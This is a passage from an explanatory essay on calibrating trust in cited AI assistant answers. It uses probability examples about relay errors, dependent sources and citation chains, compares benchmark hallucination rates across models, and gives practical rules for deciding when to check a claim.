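It is optimistic to assume that a check takes two minutes and catches every relay error. A reader who skims and misses half of the errors should check only when a mistake would lose her more than 73 minutes. Finding the claim on the page raises the passenger's confidence from 90% to 95%, while not finding it lowers her confidence to 50%, so the claim may still be true. About one check in nine would leave her at 50%, and she would then have to look elsewhere. If that took ten more minutes, the average check would take 3.1 minutes and the threshold would rise from 36 minutes to 56.

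She has no reason to check the source if she would do the same thing whatever she found. If *b* = 0.9, she would be 90% sure even after finding that the claim is missing from the source, and she may well set off for the 10:40 bus anyway.

She also doesn't need to check every claim. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit contained about 13 claims on average, so checking them all at two minutes each would take about 26 minutes. Usually only one or two claims affect what the reader will do.

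Even after she has found the claim on the page, there is a 5% chance that the source itself is wrong, and she needs a second source to catch that. If checking another source takes five minutes and would expose every such error, it is worth doing when a mistake would lose her more than 100 minutes. The sign at the bus stop may take less time to check.

### Three pages and one press release

A second source helps only if it could have disagreed with the first. Suppose a news site receives 1,000 true reports and 1,000 false ones, and its checks let through 95% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. It publishes 950 true reports and 50 false ones, so a reader can be 95% sure that a report it publishes is true.

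Suppose a second site receives the same reports and checks them equally well without looking at the first site. Of the reports the first site published, the second would also publish about 902 true ones and two or three false ones, so a reader who finds a report on both sites can be 99.7% sure of it. If a third such site also publishes it, she can be more than 99.9% sure.

But if the other two sites copy the first, they publish all 950 true reports and all 50 false ones, so a reader with three links can still be only 95% sure. Three pages that copy one press release count as one source for the same reason. Sites can also be partly dependent. If the second site copied half of the reports and checked the other half itself, agreement between the first two sites would justify about 97% confidence.

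If three sites repeat a company's press release and all give the same figure, the assistant probably hasn't misread the figure. So copies can push *f* towards 1, but they don't change *r*. In the example with *f* = 0.89, they would raise confidence from 90% to 95% at most, however many the assistant cited.

Readers can often tell when several articles repeat one source. The articles share a quotation or an odd phrase, appear within hours of one another, or credit the same organisation for a figure. That organisation's own page is usually more informative than another article.

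Sources can also form a chain, as when an assistant summarizes a news article that summarizes a press release. The article's reliability then follows from the same formula, and so on back to the release. If *f* and *b* are the same at each of *n* links, the result is:

P(true) = *b* + *f*ⁿ × (*r* − *b*)

With the earlier figures, confidence falls from 90% after one link to 86% after two and 82% after three. Locke was right that testimony weakens in such a chain, but Hume was also right about printers, because accurate copying weakens it very little. If copyists were right 99.9% of the time, it would take more than a hundred successive copies to reduce confidence as much as one link that is right 89% of the time.

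### Why no single rate fits "AI"

When the documents don't contain the answer, a model can say so, answer from its training, or guess. A model that usually declines to answer will make few unsupported claims, and a larger share of them will be true. So *b* depends partly on how readily a model guesses, which varies greatly among leading models.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with difficult questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its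 *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates for OpenAI's next models of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

A rate of 59% applies only to the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not to all its answers, and a model that knows a lot has fewer of those questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the figures gives the average results per 100 questions. The last column leaves out partial answers.

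| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about 57%, higher than Opus 5.5's, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly. Argon is rarely wrong, but it fails to give a full answer to half of the questions. A user who can easily look elsewhere may prefer Argon, since she will know to do so when it refuses. Someone who will notice a wrong answer immediately, such as a programmer whose code won't run, may prefer Fable.

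The same model can guess more or less often depending on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. Newer versions can also guess more often. The rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis advises choosing a model for the particular use when knowledge matters.

The test measures recall, so none of these percentages is a value of *b* for an assistant that has just searched the web. The company has also removed questions that had become too easy, so the models would do better on most everyday questions. But the differences between models are large enough that experience with one assistant is a poor guide to another.

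### What calibrated trust would require

To apply the formula, a user mainly needs error rates she doesn't have, for the system she is using and the type of question she is asking. Subject is a rather crude way to divide questions. In Xu and colleagues' audit, support was lowest for jobs and education, at 76.9%, apart from climate. Much of that low figure came from searches about school closures, where the cited pages change by the minute. Without those and similar live searches, support for jobs and education rose to 87.7%. Whether the answer can change within a day may therefore matter more than its subject, and so may whether the user wants a fact or advice. Xu and colleagues call for "measurable performance targets published by category" and for Google to support independent audits. Such figures would need a date and a model version to be of much use.

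A link to the exact passage would make checking faster. If it cut the time from two minutes to 20 seconds, the threshold for checking would fall from 36 minutes to six. AI Overviews are already close to this, since Webb reports that their links most commonly lead to a particular passage. But the passage needs enough text around it to show any conditions on the claim, and an answer that combines several parts of a page needs more than one passage.

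Users would also benefit if assistants marked what they had added to a source's claims. Suppose an assistant could correctly mark the 110 claims in 1,000 that its sources did not make. A reader could then be 95% sure of the unmarked claims and 50% sure of the marked ones, instead of 90% sure of everything. Even if finding another source for a marked claim took ten minutes, it would be worth doing whenever a mistake would waste more than 20 minutes. Assistants can't yet mark these claims perfectly, but they could at least label their own inferences. For example, no source stated that the passenger could catch the last bus after the play, so *f* was zero for that claim, and the two links beside it added nothing to *b* unless the reasoning was sound.

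If a factual statement has no citation, a reader should believe it only as much as she would believe an assistant that had no sources, even if the sentences around it have links.

Finally, users need feedback, since the students in Jones and colleagues' study learned which adviser to trust only when they were told the right answers. A user gets this feedback slowly from her own experience. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 76%, and she learns the truth about ten claims from each. The chance that she finds at most one mistake is 74% for the better assistant and 27% for the worse, so she could confuse the two. After 50 claims from each, she could expect about five mistakes from the better assistant and 12 from the worse, which would make them easier to tell apart. Most people don't learn the truth about 50 answers of the same kind, so they will need published accuracy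 rates as well as their own experience.

### Rules for people who will not do the sums

People won't multiply probabilities before everyday decisions, and most couldn't find the right numbers if they tried. The calculations are more useful for choosing a few habits in advance. The most important habit is to check a claim when a mistake would have serious consequences, and it works even when the error rate is only a guess.

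Suppose a user reads 100 claims in a month. She would lose five minutes for each mistake about 90 of them and five hours for each mistake about the other ten. Checking a claim takes two minutes and reveals every relay error. The table shows the minutes she would lose on average to checking and relay errors combined. It leaves out the source's errors, which are the same in every column.

| Share of claims with a relay error | Never checks | Checks everything | Checks only the ten expensive claims |
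|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75% | 95 | 200 | 32 |
| 5.5% | 190 | 200 | 45 |
| 11% | 380 | 200 | 70 |

Checking only the high-stakes claims is best in every row, even though the error rate in the last row is four times that in the first. She can therefore decide what to check without knowing the error rate, as long as she can recognise the ten high-stakes claims. Asking "What would I do differently if this were false?" will identify most of them.

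The type of claim matters too, and a second table combines it with the stakes.

| Type of claim | If a mistake would cost minutes | If a mistake would cost hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact that does not change | Accept it | Open the cited page |
| Time, price or rule that may have changed | Open the page if that is quick | Go to the organisation itself |
| Advice on health, law or money | Read the page for its conditions | Ask a qualified person |
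| Conclusion drawn from several pages | Ask which facts it depends on | Check those facts and the reasoning |
| Factual claim with no citation | Treat it as the assistant's own | Find an independent source |

These rules roughly follow from the formula. Well-known facts have a high *b* because training text repeats them so often. A timetable has a low *b* because the model may have learned an old one, and *r* is also lower if the cited page is out of date. Assistants tend to drop the conditions attached to advice when they relay it, which lowers *f*.

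Agnoli and colleagues suggest that people may do better to hide or ignore health overviews until Google improves them. That is sensible for people who would otherwise act on the overview alone. But they still have to read something, and an overview can be a reasonable way to find pages even if they disregard its text.

For 413 questions about when to seek emergency care, 94.9% of the overviews referred the user with appropriate urgency, but about 21 did not. A needless phone call takes a parent perhaps fifteen minutes, whereas a child could die if an emergency is missed. A parent should therefore call a doctor if an overview recommends it, without stopping to check the citation, or if she is still worried after reading that there is no need.
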